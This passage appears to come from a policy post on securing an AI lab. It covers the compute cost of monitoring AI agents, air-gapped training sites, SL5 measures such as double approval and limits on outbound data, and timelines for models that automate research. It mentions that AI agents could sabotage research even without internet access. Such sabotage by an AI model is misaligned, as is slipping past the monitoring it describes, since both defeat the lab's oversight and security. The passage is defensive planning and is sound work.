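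Monitoring adds a permanent cost, which OpenAI estimated at about 20% of the computing used by the monitored model activity, though this varies a lot between jobs. If the lab's 2,000 copies run on 16 accelerators each, the lab would need 6,400 more accelerators for monitoring, at about $168 million a year. An air-gapped site would need this monitoring too, because agents can sabotage research without an outside connection. The SL5 draft doesn't yet include measures specific to misaligned AI.

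The lab should train on an offline cluster now while it prepares its own air-gapped site. It should have the cluster to itself, keep the weights in one building if the training run fits, and add the SL5 measures that don't need new construction, such as double approval, signed code and a limit on outbound data. A local copy of software libraries and research papers would replace part of what the agents lose without the internet. The lab should order the building and start negotiating with chip makers right away, since both take years.

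The lab should move to the air-gapped site before its models can automate most of its research. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly reach that point in early 2027, but the SL5 task force is aiming to reach that security level in 2028 or 2029. If the model is ready before the site is, the lab will have to hold it back or accept that a determined state could probably steal it.
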